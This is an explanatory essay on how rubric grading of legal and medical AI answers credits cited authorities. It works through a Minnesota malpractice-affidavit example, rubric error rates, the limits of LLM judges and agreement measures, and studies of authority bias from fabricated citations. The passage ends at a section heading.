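# Credit for Cited Authorities in Grading Legal and Medical Answers

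## What it means for a citation to satisfy a criterion

In rubric grading, an expert lists statements about what a good answer to a particular question contains, and a grader marks each statement as met or not met. Developers of AI systems use this method for legal and medical answers, which can run to several pages and have no single correct wording. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveyed how people and machines grade open-text legal answers and found that legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged on rubric grading by a language model since 2025.

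Many of the statements on such lists concern sources. Lawyers base their answers on statutes and cases, doctors on guidelines and studies, and the experts who write the lists expect an answer to name them. But a language model can cite a source in perfect form for a plausible claim when the source does not support the claim or does not exist. A grader who gives the points anyway has given false credit. Withholding the points until someone checks the source takes time and may deny them to a sound answer, which is lost credit. How much to demand of a citation depends on what the statement calls for and on the source's purpose in the answer.

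### Points and weights

A rubric is the list of statements, called criteria, used to grade the answer to one question, and the judge is the person or model who decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) offers a typical version for law and finance. Its experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question and gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. Criteria weighted +8 or more are essential to an adequate answer, while those weighted +1 to +3 are welcome extras. Negative weights deduct points for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

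The judge marks each criterion 1 or 0, and the score follows by arithmetic:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric has weights of +10, +8, +5 and −6. An answer that meets the first two criteria but commits the fault weighted −6 scores (10 + 8 − 6) ÷ 23, or about 0.52. A model's benchmark score is its average over all questions, or zero if that average is negative. Akyürek and colleagues took this formula from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, so the same arithmetic applies to legal and medical answers.

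Their rules for writing criteria also affect citations, because each criterion must be self-contained, meaning that it includes all the information a judge needs to score the answer. In their sample legal rubric, a New Hampshire client who filmed a police officer faces a felony wiretapping charge, and the lawyer wants a defence strategy. One criterion, worth +10, is that the answer cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, 655 F.3d 78 (2011), as the prevailing law in the First Circuit. Another, also worth +10, is that the answer states the constitutional right to record officers at work in public. The expert assigned points to the case and the rule separately, and a judge can check for both using only the criteria and the answer. To check whether *Glik* supports what the answer goes on to claim about it, the judge would need the opinion itself.

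### What an authority does in law and in medicine

An authority is a source that a writer relies on for a legal or medical claim. Legal and medical authorities serve rather different purposes.

In law, a statute or a binding decision makes the rule what it is. A filing deadline exists because a legislature enacted it, and it disappears if the legislature repeals the section. Naming the authority is therefore part of the proof. Nagl, discussing what a legal rubric should reward, likewise separates reaching the right result from grounding it in authority. Authorities also have ranks. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), which presents a grading method for legal answers built at Thomson Reuters, ranks constitutions and statutes above regulations, regulations above cases, and binding cases above persuasive ones.

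A committee writes a clinical guideline by reading the available studies and recommending a course of action, but its recommendation doesn't determine whether the treatment works. Committees revise their advice, and two committees can disagree after reading much the same evidence. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure to 130/80, and a year later the European societies of cardiology and hypertension kept theirs at 140/90. An answer that cites either guideline and reports it accurately can therefore contradict the other.

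If a cited statute is current and applies to the facts, a judge who finds the rule in its text has nearly confirmed that the rule is correct. But finding a recommendation in a medical guideline confirms only that a committee recommended it, and the claim about the patient may still be outdated or contested.

### The running example: expert affidavits in Minnesota

A plaintiff wants to sue a doctor for malpractice in Minnesota. What expert affidavits must the plaintiff serve, and when?

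Section 145.682 of the Minnesota Statutes, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Certification of Expert Review; Affidavit* (2024 edition), requires two affidavits when the plaintiff needs expert testimony to establish a prima facie case.

The plaintiff's lawyer serves the first affidavit with the summons and complaint, stating that a suitably qualified expert has reviewed the facts and believes that a defendant departed from the standard of care and so caused the injury. The section leaves the definition of good care to the expert. If the limitation period was about to run out and the lawyer could not reasonably get a review in time, the lawyer can state that instead and serve the proper affidavit within 90 days.

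The second affidavit is due within 180 days after the start of discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. It names each expert the plaintiff expects to call at trial on malpractice or causation, gives the substance of their evidence and summarises the grounds for each opinion. Each expert and the lawyer sign it. The parties can agree to extend the deadline, and the court can extend it for good cause. If the plaintiff doesn't provide the second affidavit at all and the defendant asks for dismissal, the court must dismiss the claim with prejudice, which means the plaintiff cannot bring it again.

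The 180 days now run from the commencement of discovery, but until April 2014 they ran from the start of the lawsuit, according to *Certification of experts in civil cases; conforming with rules of civil procedure* (Mullen, 2014), a summary for the Minnesota House of Representatives. In *Firkus v. Harms* (2018), the Minnesota Court of Appeals found the reference to the commencement of discovery ambiguous. It chose the date when discovery *should* commence under the rules of civil procedure, which meant the patient in that case was late. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2025) later heard arguments over how to count the period in a case where an earlier appeal had interrupted it.

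Section 544.42, which is worded much the same, sets up a parallel scheme for suits against other professionals, including lawyers, architects and accountants (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025). It has the same 180-day deadline, but it does not cover doctors, and only the lawyer has to sign the second affidavit. In *Rygwall vs. ACR Homes, Inc* (2024), a mother sued a group home after her daughter inhaled food and died. The dispute before the Minnesota Supreme Court was about proof of causation, but the court quotes the two-affidavit requirement in a footnote.

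### Four kinds of criterion

An expert writing a rubric for the Minnesota question could put the 180-day deadline and its source into criteria in several ways:

- The answer states that the second affidavit is due within 180 days after discovery commences.
- The answer cites Minn. Stat. § 145.682.
- The answer cites a relevant Minnesota case on the affidavit requirement.
- The answer cites a source that supports the 180-day deadline.

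An answer can cite nothing and still meet the criterion that states the rule. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model's answer to a question about two faulty leased trailers met every criterion in the rubric but cited no authority.

The criterion that names § 145.682 has a listed authority, so the expert has already chosen the source and the judge only has to find it in the answer. The expert has presumably read the section, so there is little doubt that it exists and concerns the right subject. The answer could still misstate what the section says.

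When a criterion asks for "a relevant Minnesota case", any case the answer cites is an unlisted authority. Yu and colleagues report that experts loosened a criterion that called for either of two named Massachusetts cases by adding "or another relevant case establishing municipal liability principles". The change is fairer to an answer that cites a different good case, but the judge then has to assess that case with no information about it from the criterion. Relevance is also a matter of degree. *Firkus* decides a point about the deadline, whereas *Rygwall* only quotes the requirement while deciding something else. A judge could reasonably accept both cases or only *Firkus*.

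Of the four criteria, only the one about support explicitly requires someone to look at the source. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that criteria be self-contained, because no expert can include the contents of every source an answer might cite. Drozdov and colleagues handle part of the problem outside the rubric. Their criteria name the required authorities, and a separate check tests whether each link in the answer leads to the authority claimed.

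### Four things a judge could demand

The wording of a criterion does not settle how strictly a judge applies it. Given "cites a relevant Minnesota case", a lenient judge may pass any answer with a case name in it, while a strict one reads the case first. There are four demands a judge could make:

1. The name of the authority appears in the answer.
2. The name appears with a fitting proposition, meaning a claim that such a source could plausibly support.
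3. The proposition is true.
4. Someone has opened the source and found that it supports the proposition.

Passing a citation on the second demand is mention credit. Yu and colleagues wrote it into the instructions for their model judge, which is to pass a criterion when the answer "cites relevant authorities (cases, regulations, guidelines) with appropriate context". The fourth demand is a support check. Here is how some possible citations in an answer to the Minnesota question would fare:

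| The answer contains | Name appears | Fitting proposition | Proposition true | Source supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Relevant law: Minn. Stat. § 145.682," with no claim attached | yes | no | no claim to test | no claim to test |
| The second affidavit is due 180 days after the lawsuit starts, citing § 145.682 | yes | yes | no | no |
| The second affidavit is due 180 days after discovery commences, citing § 544.42 | yes | yes | yes | no |
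| The second affidavit is due 180 days after the lawsuit starts, citing an opinion from before 2014 that applied the old deadline | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The second affidavit is due 180 days after discovery commences, citing § 145.682 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An answer can name a source without stating a fitting proposition, because a model can list sources without using them. A fitting proposition can be false, because "fitting" means only that it concerns the right subject, and the old deadline does that as well as the new one. A true proposition can be attached to the wrong source, since a writer may know the rule from elsewhere and cite § 544.42 for it by mistake. This is a misattributed citation, in which the source is real but does not contain what the answer claims. A fabricated citation, such as an invented case attached to the correct deadline, would get the same four marks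 as § 544.42.

The old opinion supports the claim, but the claim is still wrong, so a citation can meet the fourth demand without meeting the third. A lawyer guards against this by confirming that an authority is still good law, and a judge who checks only whether the source supports the claim skips that step. The problem is probably worse for medical answers, where a superseded guideline remains easy to find and supports its old recommendation as clearly as ever.

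Mention credit passes every row of the table except the bare reference. Passing the last row is correct, and the judge did so without opening any source. The case for mention credit depends on how often citations are like the one in that row.

### Precision and recall

A grader can measure an answer's recall, which is the share of the required content it contains, and its precision, which is the share of its statements that are correct or supported. Both measures come from the study of search engines, where recall is the share of relevant results that the search returns and precision is the share of returned results that are relevant.

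Yu and colleagues illustrate recall and precision with an answer about these same Minnesota affidavits. They took four criteria from an expert's reference answer and found that the model's answer met three, so recall was 3/4, or 0.75. They also split the model's answer into six elements, including its citations to § 145.682 and § 544.42, and found that the reference answer supported four, so precision was 4/6, or 0.67. For this count, they checked the elements only against the reference answer and did not open the cited sources.

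Adding one citation to a nonexistent case would lower that answer's precision to 4/7, or 0.57. Recall would stay at 0.75, because the answer would still contain everything it contained before.

A rubric with only positive weights measures recall, weighted by each criterion's importance. Negative weights add some measure of precision, but only for faults the expert foresaw. For example, the New Hampshire rubric counts any mention of *State v. Gerring* against the answer. No expert can write a criterion for every case a model might invent, so a fabricated citation usually loses the answer no points. It can even earn points if a criterion calls for "a relevant case" and the judge gives credit for mention alone.

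## Where the authorities in a rubric come from, and how often the rubric is wrong

A fabricated case can meet a criterion that asks for "a relevant case", but it can't meet a criterion that names *Glik v. Cunniffe*. Matching names is therefore a reasonable shortcut for checking listed authorities, as long as the expert who chose them was right and the answer uses them correctly.

### What a matching name proves

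A judge can fail an answer that cites only § 544.42 on a criterion that names § 145.682 without knowing anything about either section. If the criterion instead calls for a relevant Minnesota case, a judge who sees only the criterion and the answer must rely on memory to tell *Firkus*, a real case, from an invented one with a plausible name.

Even when an answer names the same authority as the rubric, the claim attached to it may be wrong. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI neglects patient outcomes, gives a clinical example. OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions with citations, recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man and cited the 2018 American cholesterol guideline. The guideline is real and covers the subject, but the patient was three years too young for the relevant recommendation. A criterion that only required naming the guideline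 would have passed this answer.

An expert can close much of this gap by putting the authority and its holding into the same criterion. PRBench's New Hampshire rubric does so once. For 8 points, the answer must recognise that the state's supreme court requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping statute, and the criterion ends with the case name, *State v. Mueller*. A judge can compare the answer's account of the law with the expert's and never open the opinion. (Whether an answer that gives the holding but not the name should pass is unclear.)

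But experts usually try to avoid combining two requirements in one criterion, because a judge can't give half a mark. For the Minnesota question, they would probably write one criterion for the deadline and another for the section. An answer could then attribute the correct deadline to § 544.42, mention § 145.682 elsewhere for another purpose, and pass both. Splitting the criterion makes each verdict easier, but the judge no longer checks whether the answer cites the right section for the deadline.

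Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, did not accept a matching name as enough. They gave 70 management-consulting tasks to three AI research agents and had an expert grade each of the 210 reports, using about 15 yes-or-no criteria per task alongside broader quality scores. A second expert then reviewed the grading. Wherever a criterion's pass condition named a specific source, the reviewer's instructions were to open the cited source and confirm three things:

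- The link or document works and is the source that the criterion names.
- It supports the exact claim in the report, and not a nearby claim or a paraphrase that changes the figure.
- It is on the task's list of permitted sources.

If any of these failed, the reviewer corrected the verdict and recorded why. If a citation was fabricated, the reviewer sent back the whole graded report. The procedure accepts the expert's list as settling which source to use but requires proof of everything else, which seems right to me.

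### How experts write and check criteria

The legal half of PRBench has 500 questions with 9,092 criteria, and everyone who wrote for it holds a law degree. Akyürek and colleagues gave these experts five rules. Each criterion must be correct and precise. It must also be self-contained, atomic (it tests one aspect of the answer) and objective (most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it). Together, the criteria must cover everything in a perfect answer without repeating one another.

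They illustrate a negative criterion with "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. A grader can apply this criterion almost entirely by looking for the section's name, because discussing the section is itself the fault. Read literally, though, the criterion also penalises an answer that brings up Section 355 to explain why it doesn't apply.

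A second expert in the field reviewed and edited each task, an automated check looked for breaches of the rules, and the team read a random sample. Experts who had not written the task then marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree", based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

The median legal rubric has 17 criteria, so a disagreement rate of 6.1% means about one disputed criterion per rubric. That is a fairly good result for professional work, but it is limited evidence about authorities because the figure covers finance as well as law and criteria of every kind, with no separate rate for those that name a source. A reviewer can also agree that *Glik* belongs in the rubric because the name is familiar, without rereading the opinion. Reviewers judged only the criteria in front of them, so a rubric that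 left out an equally good case could still get full agreement.

Some faults remain after review. At least three criteria in the New Hampshire rubric reward some version of the argument that the officer had no expectation of privacy in the driveway, despite the rule against repetition. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks of professional and computing tasks. They found that 10 of the rubrics gave more weight to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

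HealthBench has similar problems. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of its consultations for Japan, and more than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for it, because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them.

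The expert's role also varies between benchmarks. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted criteria from an expert's reference answer, experts rewrote them, and at least one more expert reviewed the result. For *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark on summarising clinical evidence, a script generated the rubrics from structured facts, and physicians had not finished reviewing them at publication. A judge who matches a name in an unreviewed rubric is relying on a name that no expert has checked yet.

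### Comparing criteria with guidelines

Agreement between experts does not show that published authorities support them. Kaul and Khurshid looked for such support in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations started by medical professionals, with 1,135 criteria written by clinicians. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to set aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, and checked all of these by hand. An automated workflow built on the same model then searched authoritative guidelines and similar documents for a passage supporting each of the remaining 985.

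| Result | Criteria | Share of clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline has nothing on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline reports a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 | 0.9% |

After checking the results by hand, Kaul and Khurshid assumed an error rate of at most 3% and lowered their headline figure from 89% to 86%. A 3% error rate would affect about 30 criteria, more than the 28 in the contradicted group. The large majority of criteria therefore clearly have support, but the number that conflict with a guideline is uncertain.

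The other 104 criteria are not all wrong either. A criterion with no support in one guideline may have support in another, or in a trial that the committee had not seen. When a criterion contradicts a guideline, the clinician may have been mistaken or may have been following newer evidence.

Kaul and Khurshid themselves see the high figure, 86%, as a problem. Large studies of medical practice find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, and some departures presumably reflect good judgement about a particular patient. Clinicians who write criteria may rely on the guidelines and leave that judgement out. The 86% figure is good evidence that a criterion reflects published authority, but much weaker evidence that following it would help the patient.

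### Writing criteria from the guideline

Another approach starts with the source. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) automatically generated a lung-cancer benchmark from one American guideline, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's Version 3.2025 on non-small cell lung cancer. They collected the papers it cites and two further layers of citations, then froze the collection.

For each question, an AI agent specifies the relevant patients, treatment, alternative and outcome. It searches the collection for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and weaker studies. If it finds too little, it relaxes the search, for instance by accepting a broader group of patients. It then drafts an answer, extracts criteria from it and records the sources. The criteria cover both content that should appear and dangerous errors. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691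 criteria.

This gives every criterion a traceable origin, which an expert working from memory can't offer, though the agent may still have misread its sources. Chen and colleagues report that the automated judge's verdicts on answers agreed with those of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, but the judge can apply a criterion correctly even when the criterion itself is wrong. They say human validation of the rubrics is still essential.

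A rubric can also be wrong because its source was written for a different purpose. Kaul and Khurshid tested a method that other researchers had used to validate multiple-choice questions against drug labels. Their question came from a published case in which the drug ivacaftor cured a woman's pancreatitis, so the best answer was "effective, with low certainty". Given the official US label, Gemini confirmed the wrong answer, "ineffective", because the label covers only cystic fibrosis. When they attached the case report, Gemini chose the right answer. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis was caused by alcohol, so the case report had not simply led it to call ivacaftor effective in every case. One case is weak evidence about the drug, but it shows that a criterion drawn from a label, which lists approved uses, can wrongly treat an unapproved use as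 an ineffective one.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Physicians wrote the criteria, and an AI agent compared each one with about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents, then marked it as verified, short of evidence or mismatched to the patient. Physicians reviewed every finding and resubmitted each criterion until it had a complete chain of evidence.

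Each medical claim in the rubric now links to a passage in a specific version of a document, with a record of details such as the region, patient group and any threshold. Zhao and colleagues did not accept the citation of a guideline as proof that its recommendation applied to the case. Their procedure would have caught the statin recommendation for a patient three years too young if an expert had written it into a rubric.

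### When another authority would do

Even an accurate rubric can be incomplete. *Glik* arose in Massachusetts, and the New Hampshire rubric gives 5 points for noting that the two states' wiretapping statutes differ. Three years later, the same federal appeals court decided *Gericke v. Begin* (2014), in which New Hampshire police had charged a woman under that state's wiretapping law after she tried to film a traffic stop. A lawyer might well prefer to cite *Gericke*. An answer that relied on it alone would lose the 10 points for *Glik*, although it could still earn the separate 10 points for stating the right to record.

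The simplest remedy is to accept any other relevant case, as the experts in Yu and colleagues' study did, but then the grader must again judge authorities that the rubric doesn't list. An expert could instead list several acceptable cases. PRBench's sample finance rubric already does this for cash-management tactics, and requires the answer to state at least two from a list of six. A list keeps the benefit of the expert's reading, but each criterion takes more research, and the list will still miss some good cases.

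Asthana and colleagues avoid much of the problem by naming the permitted sources in the task, so an agent that uses a different source has broken an instruction it was given. By contrast, for questions built on real laboratory reports, Zhao and colleagues wrote criteria that required the answer to state a rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case.

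Models earned on average 16.5% of the points for these criteria, compared with 36.6% for applying the rule to the patient. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a response could reach the correct conclusion and still lose the points for attribution, and that answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. They defend attribution as part of good reasoning because it lets a clinician verify the advice. That is a fair reason to give credit for citing a source, but a weak reason to require a particular source that the question never mentioned.

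### Countries and dates

Medical advice depends on where the patient is. In *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), Hisada and colleagues found that 4,106 of HealthBench's 5,000 scenarios applied to Japan, but a much smaller share of the rubric criteria did. To measure the effect on grades, they scored the same answers with translated criteria and with criteria adapted to Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified. Regrading with unchanged criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, so chance explains some of the difference but not most of it.

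In one consultation about chest pain, the translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met that criterion, but 48 did once it required the Japanese number, 119, instead. The models' overall ranking hardly changed, so a benchmark can rank models sensibly while misgrading many individual answers.

Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction in the question, which helps the answering model choose the right law and gives the judge a reason to reject a case from elsewhere. Their five rules for criteria don't mention dates, which matter just as much. A Minnesota rubric written in 2013 would have put the deadline at 180 days from the start of the lawsuit. Used today, that criterion would reward the outdated answer and fail the correct one. The criterion naming § 145.682 would still work, because the legislature changed the text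 but kept the number. A judge therefore can't tell from a matching section number which version of the law the answer describes.

Chen and colleagues fix the guideline version and leave out later papers that cite it. An answer gets the same grade whenever someone runs the benchmark, but a model that finds newer advice may lose points for it. Zhao and colleagues use the latest valid version unless there is a reason to use an earlier one and the differences don't affect the criterion. They record versions, so they can find the criteria that a revised guideline affects and audit them again, though they have not yet tested this across successive revisions. They fixed their rubrics on 1 May 2026, so a fair grader would need to check whether an unexpected recommendation came from a guideline published after that date.

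A rubric that accepts a range of answers can stay correct through some changes in the facts, but only if every part of it allows for them. In one of Asthana and colleagues' tasks, a client must choose between a fixed shipping contract at $9.9 million and the spot market, where the cost depends on the current price of marine fuel. The rubric accepts any spot-market total from $9.6 million to $10.5 million, but the only decision it accepts is to sign the fixed contract. The fixed contract is cheaper only if fuel is above $612 a ton, and Asthana and colleagues put the mid-2026 price at around $600 to $650. At $600, the spot market would cost $9.81 million, so an agent that looked up the price, calculated the total correctly and recommended the cheaper option would fail.

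## What a judge does with a citation it cannot open

In legal and medical benchmarks, a language model usually applies the rubric, working only from the question, the answer and one criterion, with no way to look anything up. Its verdict on a citation then depends on its instructions and on any information about the source it retained from training.

### One grading call

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the judge's prompt, so readers can follow how it reaches a single verdict. (A different Chen and colleagues built the lung-cancer benchmark.) LexRubric has 649 Chinese legal questions with an average of 19 criteria each. For every criterion, a program pastes the conversation and that one criterion into a fixed template. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, writes a short explanation and returns true or false. Adding up the points is a separate step.

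Suppose the criterion is "cites a relevant Minnesota case on the affidavit requirement", and the answer cites *Firkus v. Harms* for its rule about when the 180 days begin. The judge can see that the answer names a case and that the claim concerns the right deadline, but it must rely on memory to determine whether the case is real and what the court held.

The judge also has only two possible verdicts. Nagl argues that a grading system should record "uncertain" and "check failed" separately from "not met", even when the criterion is yes-or-no. A LexRubric judge that cannot tell whether a case is real can say so in its explanation, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

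### What the instructions say about citations

The LexRubric prompt requires the judge to fail a criterion if the answer covers only part of it, if the wording is too general, or if the match would take several steps of inference. The only exception is that the answer need not include every item in a list that follows words such as "for example". The prompt has no rule about citations.

A judge that holds answers strictly to the criterion's wording rightly fails one that says only that "Minnesota courts have addressed this". But an answer that names an invented case matches the words "cites a relevant Minnesota case" as literally as one that names *Firkus*, so reading the criterion more strictly doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

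The same prompt works much better for listed authorities. In a LexRubric example from Chen and colleagues, the question is who gets paid first when a car is subject to a repairer's lien, a mortgage and a pledge. The answer puts the three creditors in the right order and earns 26 points for its substance. It earns nothing on the criteria that name articles of the Chinese Civil Code, because it cites none. One of these criteria requires the answer to cite Article 456 and to state that a lien takes priority over an earlier mortgage or pledge. Like PRBench's criterion on *State v. Mueller*, it includes what the source says. It also combines two requirements, which LexRubric instructs its experts not to do.

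HealthBench's grading prompt has the same two outputs, an explanation and a true-or-false verdict, and the same relaxation for examples. It also has no rule about sources. Akyürek and colleagues based PRBench's template on this prompt and published the template with their code. Their paper describes no special treatment for citations, but it defines a category of criteria called Legal Accuracy, which covers whether statements of law are consistent with "authoritative, verifiable sources". A judge without access to the sources can apply that standard only from memory.

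*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 750 questions that ask for an analysis of a Chinese legal case. It marks the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes separately, with partial credit for each. In its worked example, a divorced couple go on living together and fall out over lottery winnings. The answer gets 24 of 30 points for its analysis but only 5 of 20 for statutes. It earns those 5 points by citing Article 308 of the Civil Code, on joint ownership, and gets none for Article 303, which it omits.

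With separate marks, an answer that is missing a citation keeps its points for reasoning. Statutes were the lowest-scoring part of the case analyses for all 24 models tested, and the best model earned 53.6% of the points. Shi and colleagues also found some low-scoring answers that cited the correct statute but misstated its content. A judge who looks only for the article number would miss this error.

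When the instructions don't mention citations, the judge will probably give mention credit, accepting a citation that looks right. If it failed every citation it couldn't verify, no answer would meet a criterion that asks for a relevant case. If it relied on memory, it would favour famous cases, passing *Glik* but failing a sound, obscure decision. The wording of the criterion also supports mention credit, because "cites a relevant case" describes something the judge can see in the answer.

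Among these benchmarks, only the judge instruction by Yu and colleagues openly adopts mention credit, passing authorities cited "with appropriate context". The others appear to give it too, but this is an inference from how the judge call works. A judge that recognises a case as fabricated may still fail it, and could also apply a negative criterion such as "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information", an example in the LexRubric prompt. But the penalty would then depend on which cases the model has memorised.

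### What agreement with experts measures

Developers usually defend a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. The common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In LexRubric, the judge gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the criteria.

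For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several candidate judges grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Average kappa with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

By this measure, replacing an expert with o4-mini does not reduce consistency. That is a good result for criteria that a reader can check from the answer alone, such as whether it states a filing deadline, but it is much less informative about citations. The experts were asked to mark whether each criterion was present in the answer, and the published procedure has no step for opening the sources. If both graders judge citations by appearance, they will agree because they make the same mistakes.

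Suppose 100 answers are graded on a criterion that asks for a relevant case. Sixty cite a real case that supports the claim, 20 cite an invented one and 20 cite nothing. If an expert and a model judge both grade by appearance, they will pass the same 80 answers and fail the same 20. Their kappa is 1, although a quarter of the answers they passed cite invented cases. If the expert then looks up every case and fails the 20 answers with invented ones, agreement drops to 80% and kappa to about 0.55. The model now seems less reliable, but only the expert's grading has changed, and it has become more accurate.

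The published kappas also pool criteria of every kind, so even a complete failure on citations might hardly show.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this. When Chen and colleagues regraded LexRubric with three other models, each new judge ranked at least 98.7% of the pairs of models in the same order as the original judge. Human experts agreed with the original judge on 90%. The model judges may agree partly because they all lack the same information.

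A high correlation can also hide the problem. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as PLawBench's judge after comparing candidates with three human experts, and its scores for case analysis had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' scores. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so, as Nagl points out, it can be perfect even if every grade is three points too high. If most answers got a few undeserved points for their citations, the correlation would barely change.

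The same limitation affects comparisons between models with and without web search. Akyürek and colleagues gave several models a search tool and regraded them on the hardest legal questions. The score for o3 rose from 0.352 to 0.398, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.297 to 0.255. They attribute the losses mainly to models relying too much on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer. Searching may also have replaced some invented citations with real ones, but a judge that cannot open citations would give little or no credit for that improvement.

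### Whether citations sway the judge

A judge that cannot tell good citations from bad may also show authority bias, meaning that a reference makes it more willing to accept the accompanying claim. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues and *Justice or Prejudice?* by Jiayi Ye and colleagues both reported this bias in 2024. Both teams added fake references to answers and found that some model judges changed their verdicts.

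More recent work suggests that the effect doesn't always favour the cited claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench, a benchmark that attaches real and fabricated citations to both true and false claims. Its 220,564 prompts cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They tested seven models and used a separate model to mark whether each response was a hallucination, which here includes denying a true claim.

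The most damaging combination was a true claim with a fabricated citation. It raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with true claims that had no citation. For GPT 5.4 mini, the rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. Real citations also made six of the seven models less accurate on true claims.

When the claim was false, a fabricated citation made three models less likely to hallucinate and three others more likely, with almost no effect on the seventh. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation leads some model families to check the claim more closely and others to treat it as endorsed.

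Legal claims were the least affected, which is reassuring for legal grading, and general knowledge claims were the most affected. A fake reference to a leading journal did about as much harm as one to an obscure journal. The position of the citation mattered more than the journal's prestige. Opening with "According to" and the source was usually the riskiest format, and giving only the author and year was usually the safest.

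AuthorityBench measures susceptibility, though, not grading. Its models responded to a claim, whereas a judge decides whether someone else's answer meets a criterion. If the effect carries over to grading, a judge might give false credit, or might reject a correct statement because its reference looks dubious. The general-knowledge results need particular care because the claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic sources of their own, so even the "real" citations were borrowed from other subjects.

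Khurana and colleagues' judge could not look up sources either, so they told it whether each claim was true and gave it details of the citation. An expert who writes an authority's holding into a criterion does much the same thing.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judging more directly in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They used 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had a language model add fabricated citations to the incorrect ones. For example, one question was whether leaving a phone charging past 100% harms it. The correct answer says plainly that nothing in particular happens, while the incorrect one cites a 2021 paper in which "Sokolov et al." documented that phones die. The judge had to choose the correct answer, and a random choice would be right half the time.

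They then tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct. The other was to have the judge review its first verdict for bias and decide again.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | After reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
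| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma did no better than chance. The warning helped all three judges, and it helped more than the review did. Of the 106 questions Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. Yin and colleagues found that the reviewing model often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still reported no bias on the grounds that the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

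One of their examples involves a real source. The question is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. One answer is that the paper documented a link with vaccination, and the other, given hesitantly, is that there is no such link. The journal later retracted the paper. The reviewing model identified the retraction and called the research fraudulent, but let the first answer stand because it addressed the question more directly. A judge can therefore identify a source as worthless and still prefer the answer that cites it.

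The size of the effect is uncertain because the rewriting also made the correct answers sound casual or unsure, and Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the original pairs. Some of the errors may come from the hesitant tone. But in a parallel test, also drawn from the TruthfulQA question set, the wrong answers sounded certain, the right ones hedged, and neither cited anything. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 99.0% of the time and Gemma 92.8%. So hesitancy alone probably doesn't explain the much lower scores in the citation test, although the two tests were not a controlled comparison.

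A rubric also protects the judge to some extent. If the criterion includes the correct deadline for the affidavit, 180 days after discovery commences, a fake citation for a different deadline is unlikely to fool the judge. Bias is more likely when the judge has to decide what is correct, as with "accurately explains the consequences of missing the deadline". Yin and colleagues' warning might well help in such cases.

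The warning is much less useful when a criterion asks for a citation, because a judge following it would ignore the references it has to grade. The judge also can't use the warning to tell *Firkus* from an invented case.

### The Polish appeals-board exam

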